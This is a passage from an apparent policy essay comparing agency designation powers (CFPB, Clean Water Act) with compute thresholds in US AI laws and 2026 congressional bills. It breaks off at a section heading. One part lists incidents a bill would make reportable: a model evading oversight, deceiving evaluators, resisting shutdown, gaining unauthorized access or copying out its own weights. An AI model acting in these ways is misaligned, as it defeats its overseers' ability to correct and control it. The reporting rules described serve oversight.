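No court decided who was right. Russell Vought, the Bureau's acting director under President Trump, withdrew the Google order on May 7, 2025 and the World Acceptance order five days later. In the CFPB's *Withdrawal of Supervisory Designation* (2025), he explained that the Bureau would now focus on the largest banks and leave more to the states, which already supervised World Acceptance. He did not find that the risk to customers had gone away. Under the Bureau's rules, World Acceptance could not have asked for release until November 2025, so the change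 of administration freed it sooner than the formal process could have.

### Why most companies consented

When the CFPB published the World Acceptance order in February 2024, it reported that most companies that received a notice had agreed to supervision. Under Vought, the Bureau blamed the prospect of publicity, because since 2022 it had been able to publish the Director's order in a contested case, while companies that consented stayed anonymous. A company with good arguments might therefore agree to supervision to avoid a public document about the risks it posed to customers.

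The Bureau set out the choice in a simple model. Let s be the cost of supervision, c the damage from a public order, k the cost of contesting, and p the probability that the company loses. Consenting costs s. Contesting costs, on average,

$$p(s + c) + k$$

so a company should contest only if this is less than s. In 2025 the Bureau removed c by making the orders confidential again.

But the cost of contesting, k, remains, and when the duties are light it may be enough to explain the consents. The CFPB's *Legal Standard Applicable to Supervisory Designation Proceedings* (2025) estimates that an examination costs a company about $27,000 in staff time. If that were the full cost of supervision, a company with an even chance of winning should contest only if its legal bill came to less than $13,500. Few lawyers would take the case for that amount. World Acceptance and Google must have expected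 supervision to cost them far more, either from repeated examinations or from what examiners might find.

Consumer groups commenting on the rule argued that without published orders, outsiders cannot judge whether the Bureau is doing its job. Two banking associations suggested publishing only the names of designated companies. The Bureau rejected this idea, saying it might be worse because the public would speculate about the reasons. It defended confidentiality by arguing that designation decides only whether a company should be supervised, and does so on limited evidence. It also found that redactions could make the published orders misleading.

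The argument for secrecy is weaker for AI. Under a law like SB 53, a designated developer would have to publish a transparency report, so its status would become public anyway. The agency might as well publish its reasons, without the sensitive test details, so that developers have precedents to rely on.

### The attempt to define "risks to consumers"

In August 2025 the Bureau proposed to narrow the power by defining the risks that justify an order. The conduct would have to present "a high likelihood of significant harm to consumers" and be directly connected to a consumer financial product. The Bureau said that some earlier orders, including the one for Google, had treated even immaterial potential harms as enough, and that deciding case by case left companies unsure which standard they would face. It also asked whether it should count only potential violations of law.

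The complaint about uncertainty is fair. A company could learn from the World Acceptance order that the Bureau had wide discretion, but not much about where it would stop. The proposed definition, however, would restrict the Bureau heavily, because it would need good evidence of serious harm before it could send examiners to look for that evidence. In an AI law, a standard based on measured capability would avoid some of this difficulty, since an agency can often test a model before designating it.

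Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported that the Bureau expected to issue the final rule in August 2026, but it doesn't appear to have done so. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules* reports that House Republicans have also proposed new statutory standards for supervising nonbanks. Neither change would matter much at present. American Banker's *CFPB's deregulatory agenda aims to rewrite Biden-era rules* reported in 2025 that the Bureau wasn't supervising any institutions, and lawyers told the newspaper that designation rules have little effect in that case. A final rule could still constrain a later director, who would need another rulemaking to undo it.

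By September 2025 the Bureau had used the power on fewer than 20 companies, out of an estimated 154,430 financial businesses that might be eligible. It expected that narrowing the standard would reduce the number of examinations across the whole economy by just over one a year. The Bureau acknowledged that some companies that never receive a notice may still behave better to avoid supervision, but it expected the total effect to be small. The threat of designation also depends on the Bureau's willingness to designate companies, which it lacked for most of the power's existence.

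### Small farms under the Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a permit to discharge pollutants into rivers, lakes and streams from a "point source", such as a pipe. Congress included "concentrated animal feeding operations" in that term and left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to define them. Under the EPA's rules, an animal feeding operation confines and feeds animals for at least 45 days a year on ground where no crops or grass grow. The number of animals determines its size class.

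| Animals | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature dairy cows | 700 or more | 200–699 | Under 200 |
| Beef cattle | 1,000 or more | 300–999 | Under 300 |
| Pigs of 55 pounds or more | 2,500 or more | 750–2,499 | Under 750 |
| Laying hens, without liquid manure systems | 82,000 or more | 25,000–81,999 | Under 25,000 |

A large operation counts as concentrated on size alone. A medium one counts if its waste reaches public waters through a ditch, pipe or other man-made channel, or if a stream from outside runs through the area where the animals are. Regulators can include any other operation by designating it a significant contributor of pollutants.

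The medium class has no equivalent in American AI laws, and I think it deserves more attention than the designation power. It automatically subjects a smaller operation to the rules if a specific, observable fact is present. An AI law could similarly cover any model above 10^25 FLOP that exceeds a stated score on a named test. Developers could work out their own status, and the agency would need to designate only the models this rule missed. However, hacking skill is harder to observe than a ditch, and developers could avoid running the test.

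Before designating a farm, officials must consider its size, its location relative to the water, how much of its waste reaches the water and how the waste gets there. They must also consider slope, vegetation, rainfall and anything else that affects how likely or frequent discharges are. They can designate a farm in the small class only if they find that its waste reaches the water by one of the two physical routes that would automatically bring a medium farm under the rules, so a farm with 150 cows can't be designated merely because its manure might wash downhill in a storm.

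### Inspection before designation

The EPA's rules also forbid designating a farm unless an official has inspected it in person and decided that it "should and could be regulated" under the permit program. The CFPB works in the opposite order, designating a company so that it can then examine the company.

An inspection can reveal pollution risks that a head count doesn't measure. Two farms with 150 cows each may pose very different risks if one is on flat ground a mile from the nearest stream and the other drains into a creek through a culvert. The visit also gives the farmer some protection against a decision made from a map or a neighbor's complaint, and a chance to reroute the ditch or fence off the creek, which may remove the reason for designation.

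The inspection requirement matters more because a designated farm must get a permit, plan how it will store manure and spread it on fields, keep records and file an annual report. These duties are heavier than answering the CFPB's examiners, though lighter than the Federal Reserve's supervision of a company like MetLife. The designation rule nevertheless sets out no hearing, so the inspection serves much of the purpose that notice and a chance to respond serve at the CFPB.

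An agency could meet an equivalent requirement for an open-weight AI model by running it on the agency's own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. For a closed model, the requirement would let the developer block designation by refusing access, unless the law also let the agency demand access. The Clean Water Act deals with this by giving the EPA a right to enter premises that contain a source of pollution.

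Regulators have had the power to designate farms since the 1970s but have rarely used it. There appears to be no national count of designated farms, and the EPA's annual summaries list roughly 21,000 concentrated operations without separating out the designated ones. Inspections take staff time, and officials have to know where the small farms are. The EPA proposed in 2011 to collect basic information from concentrated operations but dropped the plan the next year. States run most of the permit programs, and in those states the EPA can designate a farm only if its pollution adds to an existing problem in the waters of another state or of a tribe.

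The automatic threshold hasn't worked especially well either. Fewer than a third of the 21,000 operations have federal permits, partly because federal courts ruled in 2005 and 2011 that the EPA can't require one from a farm that doesn't actually discharge. The low number of designations may therefore reflect the politics of regulating farms more than the merits of designation as a method.

### Petitions from outsiders

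The Clean Water Act gives regulators a related power over stormwater, the rainwater that picks up oil, metals and fertilizer as it runs off streets and roofs. In 1987 Congress required permits for the larger sources, such as industrial sites and the storm sewers of cities with at least 100,000 people. The EPA later extended the requirement to building sites of an acre or more, among others. Congress also let the EPA or a state require a permit for any other stormwater discharge that contributes to a violation of water quality standards or is a significant contributor of pollutants. Under the EPA's rules, anyone can petition the regulator to designate a discharge in this way, and the regulator must decide within 90 days, or 180 if the petition concerns a small city's storm sewers.

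Environmental groups have used these petitions to get results that regulators had not pursued on their own. In 2009, after the Conservation Law Foundation, a New England group, petitioned over Long Creek in Maine, the EPA required permits for properties there with an acre or more of pavement and roof. Courts can also review the EPA's answer to a petition. In 2018 a federal judge in California ruled that the EPA could not refuse petitions on the ground that other programs already dealt with the pollution, because the statute required it to base its decision on the discharge itself.

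An AI law could let outside testers petition in the same way. They may notice a capable model below the threshold before the agency does, and the agency would have to explain a refusal. Rivals could also petition, perhaps mainly to burden a competitor, so the agency should be able to reject a petition that contains no test results or other evidence of capability. A deadline may not produce a prompt decision, as the stormwater program shows. The EPA took more than three years to reach even a preliminary decision on a 2019 petition about the Charles River in Massachusetts, and the usual remedy for a missed deadline is another lawsuit.

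## The 2023 executive order and the state laws

American officials knew early on that a compute threshold would miss some capable models. They first tried definitions that developers would apply to themselves, and let agencies change some of the numerical thresholds. They did not give any agency the power to designate an individual company or model, a power the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has over lenders.

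### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", including their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of their safety tests.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order defined "dual-use foundation model" twice. The first definition, based on capability, covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performed well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added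 safeguards, such as training it to refuse these tasks.

The second definition was a placeholder until Commerce wrote its own, and only this definition applied to the reporting duties. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. DeepSeek-V3 had enough parameters for the first definition, but someone would still have had to judge how dangerous it was. The second would have excluded V3 without that judgment, because V3 had a thirtieth of the necessary compute. The biological threshold would also not have applied to MegaSyn, however much compute its developers had used, because it worked with small molecules, not biological sequences.

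Commerce had broad power to change the placeholder. The order required it to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting, and *Legal Considerations* reads this as letting the department choose which conditions to use as well as the numerical thresholds. I think Commerce could therefore have added a benchmark score as an alternative to compute. Such a condition would have applied to every model that met it, so this was a power to make general rules, not to designate individual models.

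In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from American companies, and others located in the United States, that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. It would also have covered owners of very large computing clusters. The proposal contained no capability test, and it dropped the executive order's separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It would not have applied to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, at any level of compute.

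The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the government to demand information from individual companies. Commerce could arguably have used the Act to question the developer of a model below the threshold without changing any definition. Critics already doubted that the Act justified routine reporting on AI, and questioning a single company because of its model's test scores would have been an obvious target for a lawsuit.

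President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so Commerce never had to decide whether to update its conditions in response.

### SB 1047's equivalent-performance clause

California's legislature tried to cover capable models below the compute threshold in the bill itself. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), or SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, the bill also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance on benchmarks" commonly used for leading models. Another clause covered models that fell short on one benchmark but were otherwise about as capable, which would have prevented a developer from avoiding coverage through a single low score.

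The legislature rewrote the clause in March and deleted it in June. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a list of the bill's versions, shows three more amendments between April 8 and June 5, but the clause had the same wording on both dates.

| Version (2024) | Compute test | Test for models below it |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, introduced | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, as industry practice and standards bodies determine |
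| March 20 | Same | Enough compute to be expected to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 |
| April 8 | "In 2024" deleted | Same as March 20 |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations *and* over $100 million in compute | None |
| Final | Same until 2027, then a compute figure set by an agency, with the $100 million floor | None |

The April change corrected a drafting error. Read literally, the earlier compute test covered only models trained in 2024. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, notes that the drafters had meant to remove "in 2024" from that test. They deliberately kept the phrase in the performance test because it fixed the standard of comparison.

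Developers, not officials, would have applied this test, and they would have had to do so before training. A developer would have had to choose the benchmarks, predict its model's scores, and estimate how a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would have scored. The comparison model was hypothetical in early 2024, when the bill's author put the largest training runs so far at about 10^25 operations.

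The capability formula that Ho and colleagues later published gives a rough way to do the comparison. A model trained t years after 2024 would be expected to match the 2024 standard if its training compute F were at least

$$F = \frac{10^{26}}{g^{t}}$$

where g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. In 2024 itself the answer is simply 10^26, so DeepSeek could honestly have concluded that V3 was not covered. With their estimate of about 6 for g, the line falls to 3 × 10^24 by 2026, and a training run the size of V3's would have been covered. If g were 2.23, the lower figure that Epoch AI derived from other experiments, the line in 2026 would be 2 × 10^25. A company planning a run of 10^25 operations that year would be covered on one estimate and not on the other, and both are reasonable.

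Because the standard was fixed, the clause would also have covered more models every year. By 2026 it would probably have included DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is far behind the frontier but ahead of Grok 3. Covering such models is defensible if a model as capable as the best of 2024 remains equally dangerous later. But if the aim was to monitor frontier models, the clause would soon have covered many developers far behind the frontier.

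The March rewrite arguably left a gap for distilled models. It covered a model only if it was trained with enough computing power to create the expectation of high performance. A developer whose small model performed well because it had learned from a stronger one could argue that the amount of compute gave no reason to expect this. The February wording depended only on how the model could be expected to perform.

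### Why the clause failed

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice". It also argued that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Obsolescence is a better argument against the compute figure than against the clause, which the drafters added to deal with that problem. The argument about small models is stronger, because the clause measured general performance and would not have covered a specialized model with a dangerous skill.

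The committee's staff supported the bill's aim but agreed that the definition lacked clarity. They asked who would decide which benchmarks were common. The introduced text at least partly addressed this by referring to industry best practices and standards organizations, but the March version dropped those words.

The uncertainty mattered because of the duties and penalties the bill imposed. Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule them out certified this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to be able to shut the model down, write a safety protocol and refrain from training if an unreasonable risk remained. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development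 cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

By April the bill protected a developer that made a good-faith mistake about whether a model was dangerous, if the developer reported the mistake and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties. The bill seems to have had no such protection for a developer that wrongly concluded its model wasn't covered. A cautious company near the coverage threshold would have had to treat itself as covered, while a less cautious one could have chosen favorable benchmarks and said nothing.

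SB 1047's Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certifications, issued guidance and advised the Attorney General on violations. The Judiciary Committee's list of its duties did not include deciding whether a particular model was covered. Under the Clean Water Act's medium class, farmers also classify themselves, but they can see whether a ditch carries waste to a stream. SB 1047 would have required developers to forecast test scores without a list of tests or an official who could decide in advance whether a model was covered.

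### The $100 million floor

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 with the performance clause still in it. The June 5 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced the clause with a requirement that the computing power also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the amendments as a response to industry concerns. *Legal Considerations* points out that this change reversed the effect of the second test. The performance clause had been an alternative to the compute test, so it covered more models, whereas the cost test was an additional condition and could only exclude models.

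Two weeks later, an Assembly committee proposed letting the Frontier Model Division reset the compute threshold by regulation starting in 2027. The final bill gave that power to California's Government Operations Agency and kept the threshold at 10^26 if the agency did not act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) reassured critics that only the legislature could change the $100 million floor.

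The $100 million cost floor left the agency almost no room to cover capable models trained with less compute. Training with 10^26 operations already cost about $100 million, so lowering the compute threshold would have changed nothing at those prices. Even with a threshold of 10^24, the agency couldn't have covered DeepSeek-V3, which cost an estimated $5.6 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the floor would also have excluded models trained with well over 10^26.

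In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote that the final SB 1047 provided no way to update its definitions except to adjust for inflation. This misstates the bill's text but comes close to describing its effect, at least for models below the threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. The legislature had already deleted the only clause that covered models below the compute threshold. Restoring that clause, which relied on general benchmarks, would have answered only part of his objection, because a specialized model may not do well on them.

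### California's SB 53

Arnold and Bernardo urged California to make updating central to its next law. They thought legislators resisted it for fear of sudden changes, agencies stretching their powers and officials without enough expertise. Their suggestions included regular reviews, public input and a clause limiting future updates, for example to models that are the most advanced in at least one field. They also recommended using capability tests alongside compute.

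SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, adopted the regular reviews and the outside input but not the test of capability. It covers foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 operations and has no equivalent-performance clause. The Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, considering input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, but only the legislature can make the changes.

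Under the law, the department should also prefer definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple to work out and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets each of these criteria better than capability does, so the department is more likely to recommend a different compute threshold than a performance test. No California official can use SB 53 to cover a specific model below the threshold. The Attorney General enforces the law and the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but neither can extend coverage to other developers.

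### New York's RAISE Act

New York briefly had a law that covered some models below the compute threshold. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model, as A&O Shearman notes. Developers could tell whether a model was covered from how they had made it, without forecasting any scores. Outsiders would have had much more trouble telling, as Anthropic's dispute with the Chinese laboratories over distillation suggests. The law also applied only to companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, which would have left out many small developers of distilled models.

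The amendments Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the distillation test and the requirement that the larger model cost more than $100 million. New York now follows California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counts the operations as California does. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

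A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. It can make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. The sentence on additional reporting doesn't specify who would have to file, but another section limits the act to frontier models, and a court would probably hold the office to that limit. The office could therefore require more reporting from covered developers, but it couldn't extend the requirements to other developers, as a designation power would allow.

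The office could perhaps write rules on how to count compute. The definition says that the count "shall include" certain kinds of training, which leaves room to argue that the count includes others, such as the compute that a developer's own larger model uses to generate training data. Such a rule could cover a few models just below 10^26, but not one like V3, which fell short by a factor of 30. A developer could also argue that the legislature had deliberately removed distilled models.

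Members of the public can report safety incidents to the office, but the act defines these as incidents involving frontier models. A serious attack using a model below the compute threshold would therefore not be reportable under the act. From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that can recommend amendments, roughly as in California. No New York official can designate a model below the threshold, and the amended act lets the office "designate" only federal laws and guidance that developers may follow instead of New York's incident-reporting rules.

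### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 315 apparently gives no official the power to designate a model below that figure, although this is less certain than for California and New York. If no official has that power, a company with a capable sub-threshold model and no larger one has no obligations under any of the three frontier laws. Each legislature would have to change its own definition to cover such a company, unless Congress preempts the state laws first.

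## The bills before Congress in 2026

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would displace the state laws, keeps their threshold of 10^26 operations. A Commerce Department official could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could add a capable model below it. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has no compute threshold. Under that bill, Commerce would decide by regulation which models are dangerous enough to cover. Neither bill had become law by December 2026.

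### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23. Their text, dated the day before, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As in California, this includes only general-purpose models, so the bill would not cover a drug-discovery tool like MegaSyn, however much compute was used to train it. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, which the European Commission probably couldn't designate.

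Any company that has trained a frontier model, or started to train one, is a "frontier developer". Its duties then increase with its size.

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months, including affiliates | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
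| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published risk framework, yearly outside audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier, which reports at least every six months |

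Size alone doesn't make a company subject to the bill. A company that had spent $10 billion on AI without ever starting a training run above 10^26 operations would have no duties under it. If the bill did let officials add a small company with one efficient model, that company would have only the duties in the first row, which resemble California's lightest tier. Breaking the reporting rules could still cost it up to $1 million per violation per day.

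The duties also apply only to a developer's frontier models. A company could train a huge teacher model, distill it into a student below 10^26 operations, and sell the student without publishing a transparency report on it. An attack that used the student wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, because the definition is limited to frontier models.

### Counting later training

The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Later training is the one ordinary way a model below the threshold can become covered without a change in the law. If a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^26 and the duties begin. The rule would cover few models as efficient as DeepSeek-V3, which used too little compute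 for later training to bring it up to the threshold.

The wording is less clear when one company trains the base model and another continues the training. In the example above, suppose a second company downloads the base model and does the reinforcement learning. The finished model is arguably a frontier model, because the compute count includes the original run. But a frontier developer is an entity that "has trained" a frontier model using more than 10^26 operations, and the second company used less than half of that. If a court accepted this argument, the model would be covered, but neither company would have to report on it.

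The count also includes compute used for any "other substantial modification", which is probably a drafting mistake. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such changes use almost no training compute, and the definition applies only to models that are already covered. A developer that improved its model by a method other than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could therefore argue that the compute doesn't count. California's version refers to other "material" modifications, which avoids this problem. Neither version mentions the compute that a separate teacher model uses to generate training data.

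The bill has no clause against evasion. It combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies when it sorts developers into tiers, but not their compute. Dodd-Frank, by comparison, lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council designate the financial activities of a company that has organized itself to avoid the law.

### Thresholds that can only rise

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run most of the act. Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary increase the compute trigger, the revenue tests and the spending tests by regulation. Every two years the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A new threshold can't take effect until 180 days after the final regulation, and it applies only to later obligations.

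The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, even though the criteria for setting them can favor lowering them. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best separates models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that don't, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold, and even on Epoch AI's low estimate the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold between reviews. If the Under Secretary concluded that models well below the threshold presented a catastrophic risk, the review could at most produce a published finding that no increase was warranted.

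The duty to set each threshold at the best level probably does not give officials the power to lower it. The paragraph that grants the authority and the paragraph on periodic review both mention only increases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, also describes the power as one to increase the thresholds and calls the act's rulemaking authority "narrow".

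There is a reasonable case for a threshold that only rises. Models stay covered as they age, so somebody has to be able to remove the ordinary ones as their number grows. Such a threshold also assures small companies that no official can bring them under the rules without an act of Congress, a limit the sponsors wanted. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, as saying the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced systems. But a model like V3 shows that a company outside that handful can still build a capable model, and the bill has no provision for that case.

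Section 9 of the bill makes the omission more serious because it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would apply to developers of any AI model, not just frontier models. A state therefore couldn't extend these obligations to companies that the federal law doesn't regulate, whether by lowering its compute trigger to 10^25 or by letting an agency designate models.

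### Models derived from a suspended one

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act goes much further than reporting. If a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce can order its developer to suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. Each order applies to one developer and its model, based on the facts of the case. The sponsors were therefore willing to let officials act against individual models, but not to let them decide which models the law covers.

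An emergency order can apply to a model below the compute trigger. Unless it provides otherwise, the order covers every model made by modifying the named model's weights, whether by fine-tuning, merging with another model or compression. It also covers any model developed after the order that is trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Neither rule has a compute minimum, so a small model distilled from a suspended one would fall under the order.

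The order covers many models, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates, the successors and assigns of either, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. That phrase closely follows the federal court rule on injunctions, which judges generally don't apply to people who act independently.

If the Secretary suspended one of Anthropic's models and a laboratory then trained a student model on answers it had already collected through fraudulent accounts, the order would apply to the student model. But the laboratory could carry on, because it would be acting against Anthropic, not in concert with it. The same would be true of a stranger who had downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it at home. A cloud company that kept hosting a suspended model after learning of the order is a harder case, because it might be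 participating in the developer's own release.

The rule on derived models mainly prevents a developer from evading its own suspension by releasing a smaller copy. It doesn't work as a designation power because it depends on a model's origin rather than its capabilities. It would suspend a weak student along with its teacher, but not an unrelated model as dangerous as the teacher. It also requires no reports on derived models, so the act could forbid a developer to release a sub-threshold model that the developer never had to describe.

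The definition of affiliate has a smaller gap. It covers companies that control each other, or share an owner, "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary the developer owns directly, though that subsidiary would usually be acting in concert with its parent anyway.

### How an emergency order works

The sponsors attached detailed protections to this power.

| Step | Rule |
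|---|---|
| Before the order | The developer gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary finds in writing that the risk is too imminent |
| Provisional order | Takes effect when the Secretary serves it, and lapses after 45 days at most |
| Developer asks for a hearing | Within 10 days of service |
| Hearing and decision | Within 30 days of the request |
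| Final order | Needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days |
| Renewal | Up to 90 days at a time, each with a new finding on current facts |
| Developer asks for release | At any time; the Secretary must answer within 14 days |
| Court review | After a final order, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. |

A developer that receives an order without notice must still get a prompt chance to fix the problem afterwards. Every order must also describe any corrective action that would remove the risk and state the conditions for ending the order.

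At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the decision, including any technical assessment, whereas a company contesting a designation before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can't demand documents and sees only a summary of the evidence in the notice. But the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence," and the Secretary chooses the hearing officer.

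The deadlines are unusually strong because the Secretary loses the order by missing them. A provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the hearing request or 45 days after service, whichever comes first. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and only after ruling on the request if the developer made one. If the developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, five days remain to issue the final order. A Secretary who hasn't decided by day 45 can't issue a final order. The Secretary also can't issue another provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. Officials at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can extend their deadlines, and the AI Act sets none for a designation.

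Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary must apply any methods that Commerce has published for assessing the danger. This would put into statute a rule similar to the one that undid MetLife's designation, where the Council departed from its own guidance without saying so. It also gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods, because a final order would then require no technical assessment, as is already the case for a provisional order.

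Developers have the least protection in the first weeks. They can't ask a court to review a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, except to argue that the law is unconstitutional. A company that received an order without notice could therefore have its main product shut down for 45 days with only the Secretary's own hearing to rely on. After a final order, the court applies arbitrary-and-capricious review and must set a schedule within 10 days of the suit, but the order stays in force unless the judge decides otherwise. Disobeying an order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to 10 years in prison.

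The definition of "imminent" catastrophic risk is also broader than the term suggests. It covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under that wording, the risk must be present or impending, but the harm could be some way off.

Even so, the timetable suggests that the sponsors thought the government could disclose its whole case and hold a hearing within 40 days of serving an order. By comparison, the Financial Stability Oversight Council's ordinary procedure can take 120 days from notice to decision.

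Coverage would also give developers some protection from the government. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8, and a developer could sue to block a restriction that ignored the section. The developer of a sub-threshold model would lack this protection, so the government could act against it under any other statute that applied.

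### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give Commerce nearly complete control over which models and developers are covered. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to issue regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" for determining which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and that designate them as covered. The Secretary would first consult developers and outside experts, and would give particular weight to whether a model is capable of the conduct that the bill makes reportable.

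Commerce could base a threshold on something other than training compute, such as a score on a private cyber test, which CAISI is already equipped to run. GLM-5.2 would then be covered if it passed, however much compute its training had used. The bill doesn't require this, and its phrase "or other thresholds" would also allow a Secretary to copy the figure of 10^26 and ignore capability.

The bill doesn't require a covered model to be general-purpose. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes almost any system that learns from data or solves tasks that usually need human perception or planning. The bill could therefore cover a tool like MegaSyn, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out, if Commerce judged that the tool could help people make chemical weapons.

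Once Commerce designates a model, its developer must report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they have happened.

- The model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain access it shouldn't have.
- Someone steals the model's weights or makes a credible attempt, or the model tries to copy them out itself.
- The model has capabilities that could seriously help attackers against important software or infrastructure, or help people without the expertise to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
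- The model shows, without prompting, that it can substantially speed up AI research in ways that could seriously affect national security or public safety.
- Any of these nearly happened and would have been a serious risk, and luck or an outsider prevented it, not the developer's safeguards.

The Secretary can add to the list by rulemaking and must require faster reports when a serious harm is imminent or under way. Congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees receive notice of those reports within 48 hours.

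This list includes capabilities as well as incidents, so Commerce may learn little from the first report on a designated model. If the department designated GLM-5.2 for its hacking skill, Z.ai would soon have to report that same skill. Later reports would be more useful, especially those on incidents, near misses and attempts to escape control, which outsiders can't learn about by testing the weights.

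Developers get substantial protection for what they report. Nobody can use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. No government agency at any level may use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Public-records laws don't apply to the information, and a developer keeps its trade secrets and legal privileges when it submits a report. But officials can still use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, or to enforce the reporting rules themselves. Anyone can also hold the developer liable using information obtained elsewhere.

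The bill's limits on using reported information could hinder designation. A report about one model may be the best early evidence that its successor should be covered too. But designating the successor on that evidence looks like using reported information to regulate the developer, which the bill forbids. Commerce would have to argue that it was preventing a risk.

The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day counts separately. The Secretary can also issue subpoenas, inspect records and order corrections, but these powers apply only to a "developer or other person subject to this section". A company that Commerce has not yet designated could refuse to answer by arguing that it isn't subject to the section. An agency may need information from a company before it can justify designating that company, and the bill doesn't clearly solve this problem.

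### No hearing, rebuttal or release

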